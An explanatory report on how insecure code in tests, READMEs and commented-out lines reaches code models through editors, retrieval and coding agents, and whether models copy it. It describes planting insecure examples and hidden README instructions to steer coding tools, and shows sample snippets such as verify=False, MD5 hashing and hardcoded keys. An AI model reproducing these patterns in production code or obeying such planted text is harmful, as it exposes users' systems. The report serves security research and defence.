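# How insecure examples in merged test and documentation files affect the code that AI models write

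## How test and documentation files reach a code model

A code model is a language model that writes or edits code. Programmers use one through an editor that suggests the next lines, a chat window, or a coding agent, which is a code model with tools for searching a project, reading and changing its files, and running its programs. In each case, the tool sends the model other text along with the programmer's request, such as the open file, related files, and the output of earlier commands. All of this text is the model's context, and the model writes new code partly by continuing the patterns in it.

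Much of that text comes from the project's repository, the store that holds its files and their history. A developer proposes a change, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged into the shared version. Besides the product's own code, a repository holds tests that check the product's results, fixtures that supply the tests with prepared data, and README files and usage examples that show newcomers how to start. These non-production files often contain things nobody would want in the product, such as fixed passwords, outdated cryptography or disabled security checks. Reviewers approve them for sound reasons, but those reasons no longer hold when a code model receives such a file while writing product code.

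*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the rest of a repository affects the security of generated code, supplies two terms. A safeguard is code that enforces a security rule, such as a bounds check or a permission check. An insecure exemplar is existing code that does a similar job without the safeguard, so an attacker could exploit it in the same way. Context poisoning occurs when insecure material in the context makes a model's output less secure, whether the material got there by accident or by design. Its visible result is propagation, in which the same kind of weakness appears in the new code.

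These definitions depend on what the code does, not on the kind of file it is in. Most experiments likewise vary insecure code in general, without separating it by file type. Their results apply to tests and READMEs only if models treat those files much like other code, which is an empirical question.

### Three insecure patterns

MITRE, an American research non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public catalogue of types of software weakness. Three of its entries cover most of the weaknesses in tests and quick-start guides.

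A hardcoded credential is a password or key that stands in the code itself. The test suite of Django, a widely used Python framework for websites, includes an example settings file with this line:

```python
# settings for a test run
SECRET_KEY = "django_tests_secret_key"
```

A Django site can use its secret key to sign cookies, the small pieces of data that a visitor's browser stores and sends back. Anyone who knows a live site's key can forge those cookies. The key in the test file protects nothing. The file's database is held in memory and disappears when the tests end, and a fixed key saves each developer from inventing one. MITRE's *CWE-798* explains that when a product ships with a fixed key, every installation shares it, anyone who can read the program can extract it, and the owner cannot change it without patching the software.

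Insecure examples appear in documentation for a different reason, which is that readers want a line of code they can follow from start to finish. The *Advanced Usage* page in the official guide to Requests, a popular Python library for web requests, includes a proxy address with the placeholder login `user:pass`. A warning against keeping real logins in version-controlled files appears directly below it. A human reader will probably notice both the example and the warning.

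Weak cryptography is the subject of MITRE's *CWE-327*, which lists MD5, SHA1 and DES among the algorithms that experts once trusted and attackers can now break. The Django test file has an example of this too:

```python
PASSWORD_HASHERS = [
    "django.contrib.auth.hashers.MD5PasswordHasher",
]
```

A password hasher turns a password into a scrambled value, so that a site doesn't have to store the password. A good hasher is deliberately slow, to hinder a thief who steals the scrambled values and has to guess passwords one at a time. This also slows down tests that log in hundreds of invented users. When Django 1.4 made a slow hasher the default, a contributor reported on Django's bug tracker that it could double the running time of some test suites, and suggested switching to MD5 "just for tests". MD5 is dangerous in production because its speed lets a thief guess passwords quickly.

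Developers still weaken hashing to make tests run faster. In the Django forum thread *Test time doubled after Django 3.2->4.2 and Postgres 10->13 update*, one developer cut the number of hashing rounds from 600,000 to one. The developer warned against production use in the new hasher's description and put a second warning above the setting that turns it on.

The last pattern is a disabled check:

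```python
import requests
requests.get("https://localhost:8443/status", verify=False)
```

A certificate ties a server's identity to a cryptographic key, so a program that checks the certificate can tell the real server from an impostor. MITRE's *CWE-295* warns that without the check, the program may connect to a malicious machine and trust the data it sends back. Test servers on a developer's own computer seldom have a certificate from a recognised authority, so the check fails and the developer turns it off.

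According to the Requests documentation, `verify=False` opens an application to interception but may be useful in local development or testing. GitHub's *Request without certificate validation*, the help page for a rule in the code scanner CodeQL, advises never using it. Only the first accounts for the file's purpose, which a code model can't determine if it receives only the line.

### An invented repository

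To follow these patterns through the tools, take an invented project called `parceltrack`, which exists purely as an illustration. Its test folder has a helper that skips certificate checks:

```python
# tests/helpers.py
def get_json(path):
    return requests.get(BASE_URL + path, verify=False).json()
```

Its README has a quick-start example with a fixed password:

```python
client = connect("https://localhost:8443",
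                 user="admin", password="parcel123")
```

A developer now opens an empty file, `src/client.py`, to create a client that fetches delivery data from the production server. A secure version leaves certificate checking on, the default in Requests, and reads the password from a protected store. An insecure version copies `verify=False` from the helper or `parcel123` from the README.

The copied `verify=False` is easy to miss because the client still connects to the genuine server, returns the right data and passes every functional test. Yu and colleagues call such code correct but exploitable. The copied password, however, fails at once if production uses a different one. It does harm when someone sets the production password to match the example, or when the client keeps the copied password as a default.

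### How completion tools assemble the context

The simplest completion tool sends the model the text before and after the cursor. One of the methods that Yu and colleagues reproduce uses only this text, and another uses a longer stretch of the current file and adds the declarations that the file imports.

If the prompt contains only the prefix and suffix, neither the helper nor the README of `parceltrack` can reach the model while the developer works in `src/client.py`. Tests and examples can still reach it when they are in the same file as the code being edited. Rust programmers conventionally keep unit tests in the same file as the code under test, and Python programmers often put usage examples in a function's description. The prompt then shows that an insecure line belongs to a test or example only if the window includes the marker that opens the test module or description. If the window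 starts halfway through a test, the line looks like ordinary code.

Completion tools can also search other files, using the text before the cursor as the query. The search can add a test helper to the model's prompt by the same steps as in a retrieval system.

### How next-edit tools assemble the context

Next-edit tools predict the next change a developer will make, possibly elsewhere in the file or in another file, and the developer can press Tab to accept it. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined two such tools with public source code, GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code and the Zed editor. Eight kinds of action, including typing, deleting, undoing, selecting text and moving the cursor, trigger a prediction without the developer asking for one.

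The tool then collects six components. The right-hand column applies them to the invented project.

| Component | What the tool collects | Route for the helper or the README |
|---|---|---|
| Recently viewed code | Files and snippets the developer has lately looked at, with preference for related ones | Opening either file to look something up can be enough |
| Edit history | Recent insertions and deletions, including text the developer has undone | A developer who has just edited the helper brings those lines along |
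| Structural context | Code around the cursor, out to the enclosing function or class | Only if the example sits in the current file |
| Cross-file dependencies | Functions and other definitions from elsewhere in the project, found through a symbol index | The helper can enter as a function; the README, being plain text, has no obvious route |
| File outline | Names, signatures and declarations in the current file | None from another file |
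| Diagnostics | Current errors and warnings for the file | No direct route |

The tool then arranges the components in a prompt under separate headings and marks the region that the model may change. The model returns a new version of the region, and the tool compares it with the old one and shows the developer the difference as a suggestion.

Whether the prompt still shows a file's role after these steps depends on small formatting details. In the sample Zed prompt that Lyu and colleagues print, the recently viewed file has its full path, but the cross-file dependency has only a file name. Neither is labeled as test or production code. In that format, `tests/helpers.py` would keep its folder name if it were the recently viewed file but would appear as `helpers.py` if it were the dependency. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a separate risk, which they call context mismatch, and they built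 experiments that include insecure test code as context when a production file is being edited.

Having several routes to the model also makes files harder to exclude. Lyu and colleagues describe a developer who briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key in the editor Cursor, which later suggested the key in plain text. The suggestions continued after the developer listed the file in `.cursorignore`, which keeps files out of the editor's index. The key was coming from recently viewed code, which bypassed the index. A team that excludes its test folder from indexing could find that its test files still reach the model the same way.

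### How retrieval systems choose files

A retrieval system searches the repository for material related to the task. Yu and colleagues ran thirteen methods of choosing context through the same procedure. Each method takes the written requirement, the file that needs the new code and the rest of the repository, and returns a ranked list of pieces, often single functions. The procedure then removes duplicates, joins the pieces in rank order and cuts the result at 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

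A test or README can enter when the method ranks the pieces, and the rule for ranking decides how easily:

- Similarity search looks for shared words or related meaning. The common scoring formula BM25 gives more weight to rare words that the query and a candidate have in common. A test calls the same functions as the product and uses the same vocabulary, so the `parceltrack` helper is a natural match for a request to write a client.
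- Dependency search follows imports and definitions outward from the target file. Product code rarely imports its own tests, so this rule should let in fewer of them, although a method that also gathers neighbouring files may still pick some up.
- Repeated search lets the model write a draft and then uses the draft as a new query. If the draft contains `requests.get`, the next search may well land on the helper.

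A README can also reach the model because a rule always includes it. One comparison condition in the study uses the files that BM25 ranks highest plus the README, a configuration the researchers took from an earlier benchmark. In `parceltrack`, that configuration would include the fixed password in the quick-start example even if that example were unrelated to the request.

Yu and colleagues describe their methods in terms of similarity, imports, dependencies and security-relevant data flow, not whether a file is product code, a test or documentation. A tool may print the file path with each piece of code, but cutting files into pieces can remove other clues. The Django developer's warnings are comments, so a piece that begins one line below a comment omits the warning. The caution under the proxy example in the Requests guide can also be cut off.

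### How coding agents gather context

An agent builds its context as it works, by running searches, opening files, making edits, running tests and reading the results. In their study of SWE-agent and Claude Code, Yu and colleagues define an agent's observed context as every region of the repository that a tool returned to it, after the tool had shortened long output.

Non-production files can reach the model in more ways through an agent than through any other design. An agent asked for a `parceltrack` client might open the README to learn how the project works, search for `requests.get` and find the helper, then run the test suite and receive parts of the test code in an error message. These steps are useful because tests and usage examples are often the clearest account of how an interface behaves.

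Agents probably preserve information about a file's role better than retrieval systems do, because an agent names the path when it opens a file, and search tools usually print paths beside their matches. But the path may be far from the code by the time the agent writes anything. Yu and colleagues recorded which regions an agent came across, but did not track whether those regions were still in its context at the final edit. Even when the path remains in context, experiments are needed to show whether models discount a file's contents because they see `tests/` in front of its name.

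### Accidents, planted examples and hidden instructions

Insecure material in a merged file can come about in three ways, and they call for different defences.

The developer who wrote the `parceltrack` helper wanted the tests to run, and any influence on a code model is accidental. Lyu and colleagues study this situation. They assume that the contamination comes from files already in the project and do not consider outside attackers. Yu and colleagues study a similar situation, in which they insert insecure examples into the context themselves but use only ones that occur naturally in the repositories.

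A planted example is an insecure one that someone adds to influence a model. Suppose a stranger contributes useful tests to `parceltrack` with `verify=False` in the helper, hoping that a coding tool will later copy the setting into the product. The file could be identical to one written without that intent. A reviewer would have little reason to object, because the line is normal in a test and harmless there.

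A model responds to the text and has no access to the author's motive, so measuring how strongly an accidental insecure example changes the output also gives some evidence about the effect of a planted example with the same wording. It doesn't show how often attackers try to plant such examples or how often projects merge them.

An attacker can also hide an instruction to the model in a file, such as a README note that all clients for this project must switch off certificate checks. The note can sit inside a comment that the web page does not display. Researchers usually call this indirect prompt injection. It succeeds if the model treats text from a file as an order, whereas an insecure example succeeds if the model treats code as a pattern to continue. A filter that searches for commands might catch the note but would miss the insecure example. Filtering is harder still because some projects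 keep legitimate instructions for coding agents in their repositories. Later experiments measure planted examples and hidden instructions separately.

### How studies score security

To say that an insecure example changed the output, a study needs a way to decide which outputs are insecure. Three methods are common.

Static analysis checks code against rules without running it. GitHub's CodeQL rule flags `verify=False`, so it would catch the copied line in the `parceltrack` client. Such rules are easy to apply to thousands of outputs and work well when the weakness has a recognisable form. Lyu and colleagues rely mainly on a static checker for the open model they test. Some suggestions are too incomplete for the checker to analyse, so they also search for telltale text and have a language model judge the code. They count a suggestion as vulnerable if any of the three methods flags it, which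 catches more real cases but probably also produces more false positives.

A proof-of-concept exploit is an input or program that shows an attacker can trigger the weakness. For the `parceltrack` client, a tester could set up a false server with the wrong certificate and see whether the client sends its password. Yu and colleagues score this way. Their tasks come from real, published vulnerabilities. They remove the vulnerable stretch of code, have a model write it again, and then build the project, run functional tests and launch the exploit. Each attempt ends as unbuildable, incorrect, correct but exploitable, or secure. The secure pass rate is the share of all attempts that pass both the functional tests and the exploit check. It follows that

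functional pass rate = secure pass rate + correct-but-exploitable rate

and a change in the context can therefore produce more working code and more exploitable code at the same time.

In manual review, a person reads the code or attacks it by hand. This works best for unusual cases but is slow, so researchers tend to use it on small samples or to check an automatic method. In Yu and colleagues' study, a manual audit agreed with the automatic verdicts in 95.7% of cases. Lyu and colleagues judged suggestions from commercial code editors by hand because those tools offer no interface for automatic testing.

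Rates from studies that score code security differently are hard to compare directly, because the choice of method can change the result. When Yu and colleagues applied static analysis and exploits to the same 28,984 working pieces of code, the two methods gave different results for 36.8% of them. Static analysis missed 40% of the code that the exploit broke and flagged 27% of the code that withstood it. Some of those flags may be correct, since an exploit tests only one line of attack. With variants of the original exploits, the researchers broke 7.3% of the code that had resisted at first. "Secure" in an exploit-based study means secure against the attacks that the researchers tried.

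Studies also report change either in percentage points or in relative terms. If the share of insecure outputs rises from 40% to 46%, it has risen by 6 percentage points, or by 15% in relative terms, because 6 is 15% of 40. A rise from 2% to 8% is also 6 points, but the share has quadrupled. Percentage points show how many more outputs in every hundred are insecure, while a relative figure without its starting value can make a rare problem look common.

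## Why a code model repeats the insecure patterns it has seen

If the model writes the `parceltrack` client with `verify=False`, the setting may come from the test helper in its context or from the many similar lines in the public code it was trained on. A team can remove the copy in the context by cleaning up its test folder, but it has no influence over the model's training.

### From training data to the next token

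A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The tool picks a token, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, developers show the model a huge collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most developers then train the model further to follow instructions, but much of its ability with code comes from learning to predict text.

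*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) points out that code models are meant to produce the most likely continuation, and that public training code is not guaranteed to be secure. Nothing in the prediction step favours secure code. Even a safe default can make an insecure continuation more likely. Requests checks certificates by default, so a programmer who wants the check usually writes nothing. Programmers mostly type `verify=` to change the default, which makes `False` a likely continuation after those characters.

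The model's parameters stay fixed while it writes, but the probability it assigns to each token also depends on all the text in its context. A helper that sets `verify=False` can therefore make the same setting more probable a few hundred lines later. Researchers call this kind of adaptation to examples in a prompt "in-context learning."

Training and context can also work together, since an insecure line in the context may simply bring out a habit that the model already had. To separate them, an experiment has to change one and hold the other still:

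- To measure the effect of the context, researchers give one model the same task with insecure examples, with secure examples and with none. The result without examples shows what the model does from its training and the request alone.
- To measure the effect of training, they use the same kind of prompt throughout and compare code that was in the training data with code that was not. This requires access to the training data, which few developers publish. When Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard, only two had open training data.

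Occasionally the output shows whether part of it came from the context or from training. If the new client calls a function whose name exists only in the `parceltrack` helper, the name came from the context. If the client contains a long random key from a stranger's project, and the key was not in the prompt, it came from training. `verify=False` is too common to trace this way.

### How examples in the context change the prediction

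Language models can learn from examples in a prompt, even though nobody designed them to. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential explanation of this ability. It opens with a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaking off after "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt never says that the task is to name nationalities.

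On their account, the ability comes from the consistency of ordinary documents. A biography continues as a biography, so a model that predicts its next sentence well must pick up what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. With a prompt full of examples, the same skill picks out what the examples have in common. For a list of possible concepts, the account comes down to one formula:

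p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each concept predicts its own continuation, and the prompt determines how much weight each prediction gets. With more examples, the weight can shift to a single concept.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the predictions become as accurate as possible, provided the right concept differs clearly enough from the others. In small models they trained on artificial data, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the hidden concepts in the training data were crucial to in-context learning. The proof assumes that the model has matched its training data exactly and that a simple statistical process generated that data. Neither is true of a commercial code model, so the theory describes a possible mechanism but does not establish that it operates in real repositories.

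It also leaves open how broad a concept is. The `parceltrack` helper could be evidence for "requests in this project skip certificate checks" or for "careless people wrote this project", and these would affect new code very differently.

### Copying a line or judging its author

The narrow hypothesis, local copying, is that the model finds code in its context that does a similar job to the code it is writing and reuses the pattern, whether safe or unsafe. The broad hypothesis, author inference, is that insecure code in the context shifts the model's predictions towards what a careless programmer would write next. Both hypotheses describe changes in probabilities, and neither requires the model to hold an opinion about whoever wrote the code.

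Local copying and author inference predict different results when the model is asked for a different kind of code. Suppose a developer asks for a function that finds parcels in a database by customer name. An insecure version pastes the name straight into the database command, so an attacker can type in a command instead of a name (SQL injection). The test helper contains nothing about databases, so under local copying its `verify=False` should not make the insecure version more likely. Under author inference it should, because people who are careless with certificates are more likely to be careless with database commands.

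The hypotheses also disagree about other changes to the context:

| Material in the context | Local copying predicts | Author inference predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code with an unrelated type of weakness | Little or no effect | Less secure new code |
| A matching insecure line in a file labelled as a test | A strong effect, because the code still matches | A weaker effect, because careful developers also write such tests |
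| Buggy code with no security weakness | Little effect on security | Less secure new code |
| One secure match in an otherwise careless project | A more secure version of that operation | A smaller benefit |

The test-label comparison is the least conclusive of these, because a model could learn in training that `verify=False` is common under `tests/` and rare under `src/`, and copy it less for that reason alone.

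The most direct evidence so far favours local copying. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found only small, inconsistent changes when neighbouring code had types of weakness that did not apply to the new task.

Models can nevertheless associate insecure code with a kind of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that after OpenAI's o3-mini was trained with rewards for insecure code, the reasoning it wrote before answering sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in place of its usual role as ChatGPT. Training changes a model's parameters, but a file in the context does not, so the experiment doesn't show that reading a careless test file is enough to trigger the association.

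### How much each example should count

If a model does treat insecure code as evidence about a project, Bayes' rule shows how quickly that evidence could build up. It starts from the odds that the project's convention is insecure and multiplies them once for each example:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing an insecure example in an insecure project divided by the probability of seeing it in a secure one. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.10 that the convention is insecure, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a certain kind of file contains the insecure line in 40% of insecure projects and 10% of secure ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. One example raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 0.31. Three examples raise the probability to 0.88, and five raise it to 0.99.

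A reader who knows how developers write tests would infer less from a test helper. If the line appears in 60% of such helpers in insecure projects and 50% in secure ones, the ratio is only 1.2. Three examples then raise the probability that the project is insecure to about 0.16, and it would take thirteen to pass one half, compared with two at a ratio of 4. The practical question about non-production files is which of these readers a model resembles.

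The calculation treats every example as new evidence, but in a real repository three helpers may be copies of one another and together reveal little more than one does. Language models also seem to give less weight to each further example. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, up to 128 example answers in the voice of a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. They then asked the model whether it would make a further statement and measured the probability it gave to the answer that fitted the persona. In their formula, the logarithm of the odds grows with the number of examples raised to a power below one, so each further example adds less than the one before.

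The right-hand column of the next table applies that idea with an invented power of one half, so that four examples count as two.

| Insecure examples read | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 4, with diminishing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Across five personas, the formula's predictions for held-out results correlated with the actual results at 0.98 on average. The same fit also covered a second intervention, in which the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly. The typical curve stayed low, rose steeply and then levelled off, so one more example could have a large effect or almost none, depending on how many the model had already seen.

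Bigelow and colleagues worked with personas and relabelled sentences about finance, so a developer can't use their curves to predict how many insecure helpers a code model can read before its output changes. That number also depends on the starting probability, which may differ between a model with extensive security training and one that has only learned to predict code.

### The Codex test with buggy examples

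Chen and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment on code in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models. They expected Codex to continue confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even when it could do better, but their test with worked examples measured ordinary bugs.

The researchers used 158 short Python exercises, each with a written description, a correct solution and tests. For 30 of them, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Most of the buggy solutions ran without errors but returned wrong answers. Before each task, the researchers placed three examples from the 30, excluding the task itself, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. Other prompts had no examples, or included an instruction to write correct code even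 if the earlier code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. Buggy examples harmed the code, but correct examples also improved it, since Codex did better with them than with no examples.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the model was matching the quality of the code in its prompt, since it wrote better code after correct examples. They thought the unfamiliarity of buggy code was unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the training data came from GitHub, which contains plenty of poor code with the same sort of mistakes.

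*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that larger Codex models wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples, but improved more with size when the prompts were clean. In invented figures, a small model might solve 25 exercises after correct examples and 20 after buggy ones, and a large model 45 and 30. The large model does better in both cases, but the gap between correct and buggy examples grows from 5 exercises to 15.

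Better in-context learning could produce that result. In Xie and colleagues' artificial data, larger models learned more from the examples in the prompt even when they were no better at predicting the training text. A model that is better at learning from its prompt may also adapt more closely to bad examples there.

More recent evidence weakens any general claim that larger models repeat more mistakes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found little difference between the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of the open StarCoder2 model in how often they reproduced known bugs. They didn't compare clean and buggy prompts, however, so their finding neither confirms nor overturns the Codex result.

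The Codex test supports author inference more than the work on unrelated weakness types does. The buggy examples solved other exercises, so the model usually had no matching solution to copy, but it still wrote worse code. Local copying could explain part of this, because an off-by-one error can recur in almost any loop. The results may also differ because the researchers measured different things. General sloppiness could spread from one function to the next, while a specific security weakness can recur only in code that performs a matching operation. Chen and colleagues tested short exercises and ordinary bugs, and none of their examples were test files or READMEs.

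### What models repeat from their training

Model developers take training data largely from public repositories, which include tests and usage examples as well as product code. Unless developers filter the data, the model trains on all of it. Old mistakes also stay in these repositories after their authors fix them, because other projects keep copies. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an analysis of Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, in which 17% of files were copies that had a newer version. About 17% of those newer versions fixed a bug. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that nearly 3% of the files contain a bug already fixed elsewhere.

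Asare and colleagues ran an early test of how a commercial tool handles such history. They chose 153 published vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, cut each file off just before the vulnerable code and asked GitHub Copilot to continue. They prepared the files in a different editor so that Copilot could not pick up the original code from an open window. They sorted each suggestion by whether it repeated the vulnerability, matched the later fix or did neither. Three programmers judged whether suggestions worded differently from both versions were close enough to count as a match.

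| Copilot's suggestion | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same vulnerability as the original | 51 | 33.3% |
| Same fix as the later correction | 39 | 25.5% |
| Neither | 63 | 41.2% |

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, because it avoided many mistakes that people had made. The comparison is lopsided because they selected only cases in which a person had written a vulnerability, which made the human failure rate 100% by design. The 33% is also not a rate for everyday use, since the sample contains no code that people got right. The researchers also did not check the "neither" group for new weaknesses.

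The study is weak evidence about training in particular. Asare and colleagues had no access to Copilot's training data and found no definitive evidence of memorisation. The prompt also included the code before the mistake in each file, and the style of that code could have influenced Copilot's continuation. The difference between 51 vulnerable and 39 fixed suggestions is small enough to be chance. The trend by publication year was clearer. Copilot produced the fix in 16% of cases for vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 41% for those from 2019, while the share of repeated vulnerabilities barely changed. The vulnerabilities were in the projects' code, and the study did not report separate results for tests or documentation.

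Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, asked seven models to complete Java code at places where real projects had once contained bugs. As in earlier work, the completions were about as likely to be buggy as correct, and they were correct much less often than completions of ordinary code. About 44% of the bugs the models wrote matched the historical ones. The models may have repeated bugs they had seen, but a model can also make the same natural mistake as a programmer without having seen that programmer's code.

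Al-Kaswan and colleagues addressed that objection by checking the training data. They took 16,899 one-statement Java bugs with their fixes and used a compact index of Stack v2 to estimate which versions the dataset contained. They estimated that it contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the fix for 14% and only the bug for 7%. They then gave each model the code that came before the bug, generated five continuations and looked for exact matches.

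The models repeated the bug far more often than the fix in every group, even where the training data contained neither, so much of the tendency does not depend on having seen that particular bug. Training data that contained only the bug raised the rate further, while data that contained only the fix helped little. Like the work of Asare and colleagues, the study used only places where a programmer had made a mistake, so the bug was probably a natural continuation of the code.

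Training may not explain all of the increase found when a model had seen only the bug. Those bugs had lasted an average of 14,152 commits before being fixed, compared with 4,735 for bugs in pairs where neither version appeared in the training data. Long-lived bugs may look especially plausible, so a model might write them more readily even if it had never seen them. Settling this would require training otherwise identical models with and without the bugs.

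The models' probabilities also gave mixed results. For one StarCoder2 model that had seen only the bug, comparing the least probable token in each version favoured the fix in 78% of pairs, while comparing the average probability across all tokens favoured the bug in 62%. A model can thus rate the correct version higher on one measure and still generate the bug. The study covered small open models and ordinary Java bugs and didn't separate test files from product code, so its rates don't apply directly to the security of current commercial tools.

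### Memorised credentials

Credentials can give clearer evidence of the training route because some are practically impossible to guess. A random key of 40 hexadecimal characters has about 10<sup>48</sup> possible values. If a model produces a real key that isn't in its context, the model has memorised it.

Most passwords in non-production files are easier to guess than those used in production. A model could produce `user:pass` because thousands of guides use it, and `parcel123` because people often add digits to a product's name. It can also invent a string with the right length and format. Researchers who find a credential in generated code must therefore check whether it existed before the model produced it.

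Low overall rates of copying offer little reassurance. Asare and colleagues quote a GitHub estimate that Copilot copied passages of more than 150 characters from its training data only 1% of the time. A 40-character key is too short to be counted in that estimate, and it can do serious harm even if it appears only once.

A model is more likely to memorise code that appears repeatedly in its training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found some pieces of code dozens or hundreds of times in the training collection, probably because developers had copied files or whole projects. Test settings and quick-start examples also spread by copying. A model that repeats Django's `django_tests_secret_key` reveals no secret, but the key becomes dangerous if the model puts it in a live site's settings.

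*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 research papers, still lists the memorisation of sensitive data among the risks of training code models. Chen and colleagues had already advised treating any secret in public training code as compromised, and warned that attackers might deliberately corrupt such data. For `parceltrack`, deleting the password `parcel123` from a public README would keep it out of future contexts but would not remove it from a model already trained on it. If the password also works on the production server, the owner has to change it there.

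## What surveys and case reports show about insecure examples in real repositories

Surveys of real repositories show that defective code and hard-coded credentials are common, but most of them count all files together. The few figures for specific kinds of content cover commented-out code and configuration files, not tests or READMEs.

### Old code left in comments

Developers often disable a line by turning it into a comment instead of deleting it. Suppose someone repairs the `parceltrack` client and leaves the earlier version in place:

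```python
# response = requests.get(url, verify=False)
response = requests.get(url)
```

The first line is a comment, so it never runs and can't expose anyone's data. But a completion tool that sends the model the text around the cursor will send the comment too.

In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how common commented-out code is in 6,403 Python repositories on GitHub. Each repository had more than 1,000 stars from GitHub users and had commits (saved sets of changes) after December 2022, so the sample leans towards popular, maintained software. Commented-out code appeared in 84.62% of the repositories and in 13.09% of their roughly one million Python files. It made up just under 5% of all comment lines.

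To find out how much of this code was defective, the researchers removed the comment marks and ran CodeQL on the result. CodeQL does not analyse comments, which is one reason bad code can remain in comments for years. Of the 51,077 commented-out lines they analysed, 10,824 (21.19%) had a detectable defect.

The one-fifth defect rate can't be generalised to all commented-out code. Restoring old lines often broke the file's syntax, and Huang and colleagues dropped every file in which that happened. The lines they analysed are only about 5% of those they had found, and came from files with about three commented-out lines each, compared with nearly eight across all files that had any. They note that their method may have missed defects. It could also have created some, since an old line restored beside its replacement may produce a redundant assignment that CodeQL reports. The paper also gives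 a defect rate for whole repositories, but it lists more defective repositories (3,055) than defective files (3,023), which is impossible.

The survey counts defects of every kind, and most of them probably have nothing to do with security. For a later experiment, the researchers sampled 1,000 defects from the live code in the same collection, in proportion to how often each type occurred. Of these, 207 were vulnerabilities, and most of the others were ordinary errors or code that was hard to maintain. If commented-out code had the same mix, about 4% of the analysed lines would contain a security weakness. This rough estimate covers product and test code together.

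Huang and colleagues also found that when commented-out code closely resembled live code in the same file, it was one to eight lines above the live code in 63% of cases and one to three lines below it in another 7%. Even a tool that sends the model only a short stretch of text before the cursor would therefore often include the old version while a developer is rewriting the new one. Experiments, including one by the same researchers, test whether the model then follows the old version.

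### Credentials in repositories and setup guides

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers added 28.65 million hardcoded credentials to public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked credentials, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded credential in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored and in 32.2% of the internal ones. The company suggests that developers take less care with private code because they assume outsiders won't see it. The internal figure is probably more relevant to programmers who use coding tools at work, but GitGuardian can scan private code only with the owner's permission, and the owners who give it may not be typical.

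These totals are a poor guide to credentials in tests and examples. To avoid false alarms, GitGuardian filters out strings that look like credentials but probably don't give access to anything, and the company accepts that this will discard some test and dummy credentials. The filter might drop `parcel123` in the `parceltrack` README, for example, or Django's `django_tests_secret_key`. This makes sense for a company looking for keys that a thief could use, but a model can learn from a dummy password to put passwords in code, so the totals leave out some of the most relevant examples.

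GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it found them. The company partly blames documentation. Several popular setup guides show a key typed directly into the configuration, as in `--figma-api-key=YOUR-KEY`, and examples for the Postgres database include a username and password in the address. A user who follows such a guide replaces the placeholder with a real key and may then commit the file.

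The explanation is plausible, but GitGuardian didn't compare people who had followed these guides with people who hadn't. The tools need a key, and someone in a hurry might type it into the configuration even without an example to copy. If the guides do have this effect, human readers are already treating quick-start examples as the normal way to write a real configuration, which is what people fear code models will do.

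Leaked credentials also tend to keep working for years. GitGuardian retested a set of leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Replacing a key means finding every build system, repository and stored program image that uses it, and missing one can break something, so many owners don't replace it. They have even less reason to replace a test password that protects nothing.

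### Why scanners pass over test files

Automatic scanners could find many of these examples, but several scanners skip test files by default. Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, comes with a list of ignored paths that includes common test folder names. The PHP scanner described in SymfonyInsight's *Ignore a specific file or directory* also skips fixtures.

GitHub's code scanning reports weaknesses in tests, and GitHub's help page *code scanning alerts* says the service labels these alerts by file path. In an older forum thread, *Application Code?*, a GitHub engineer says that the "application code" filter leaves out tests and documentation. A developer who reviews alerts with that filter on will not see the alert for the `parceltrack` helper, even though GitHub has recorded it.

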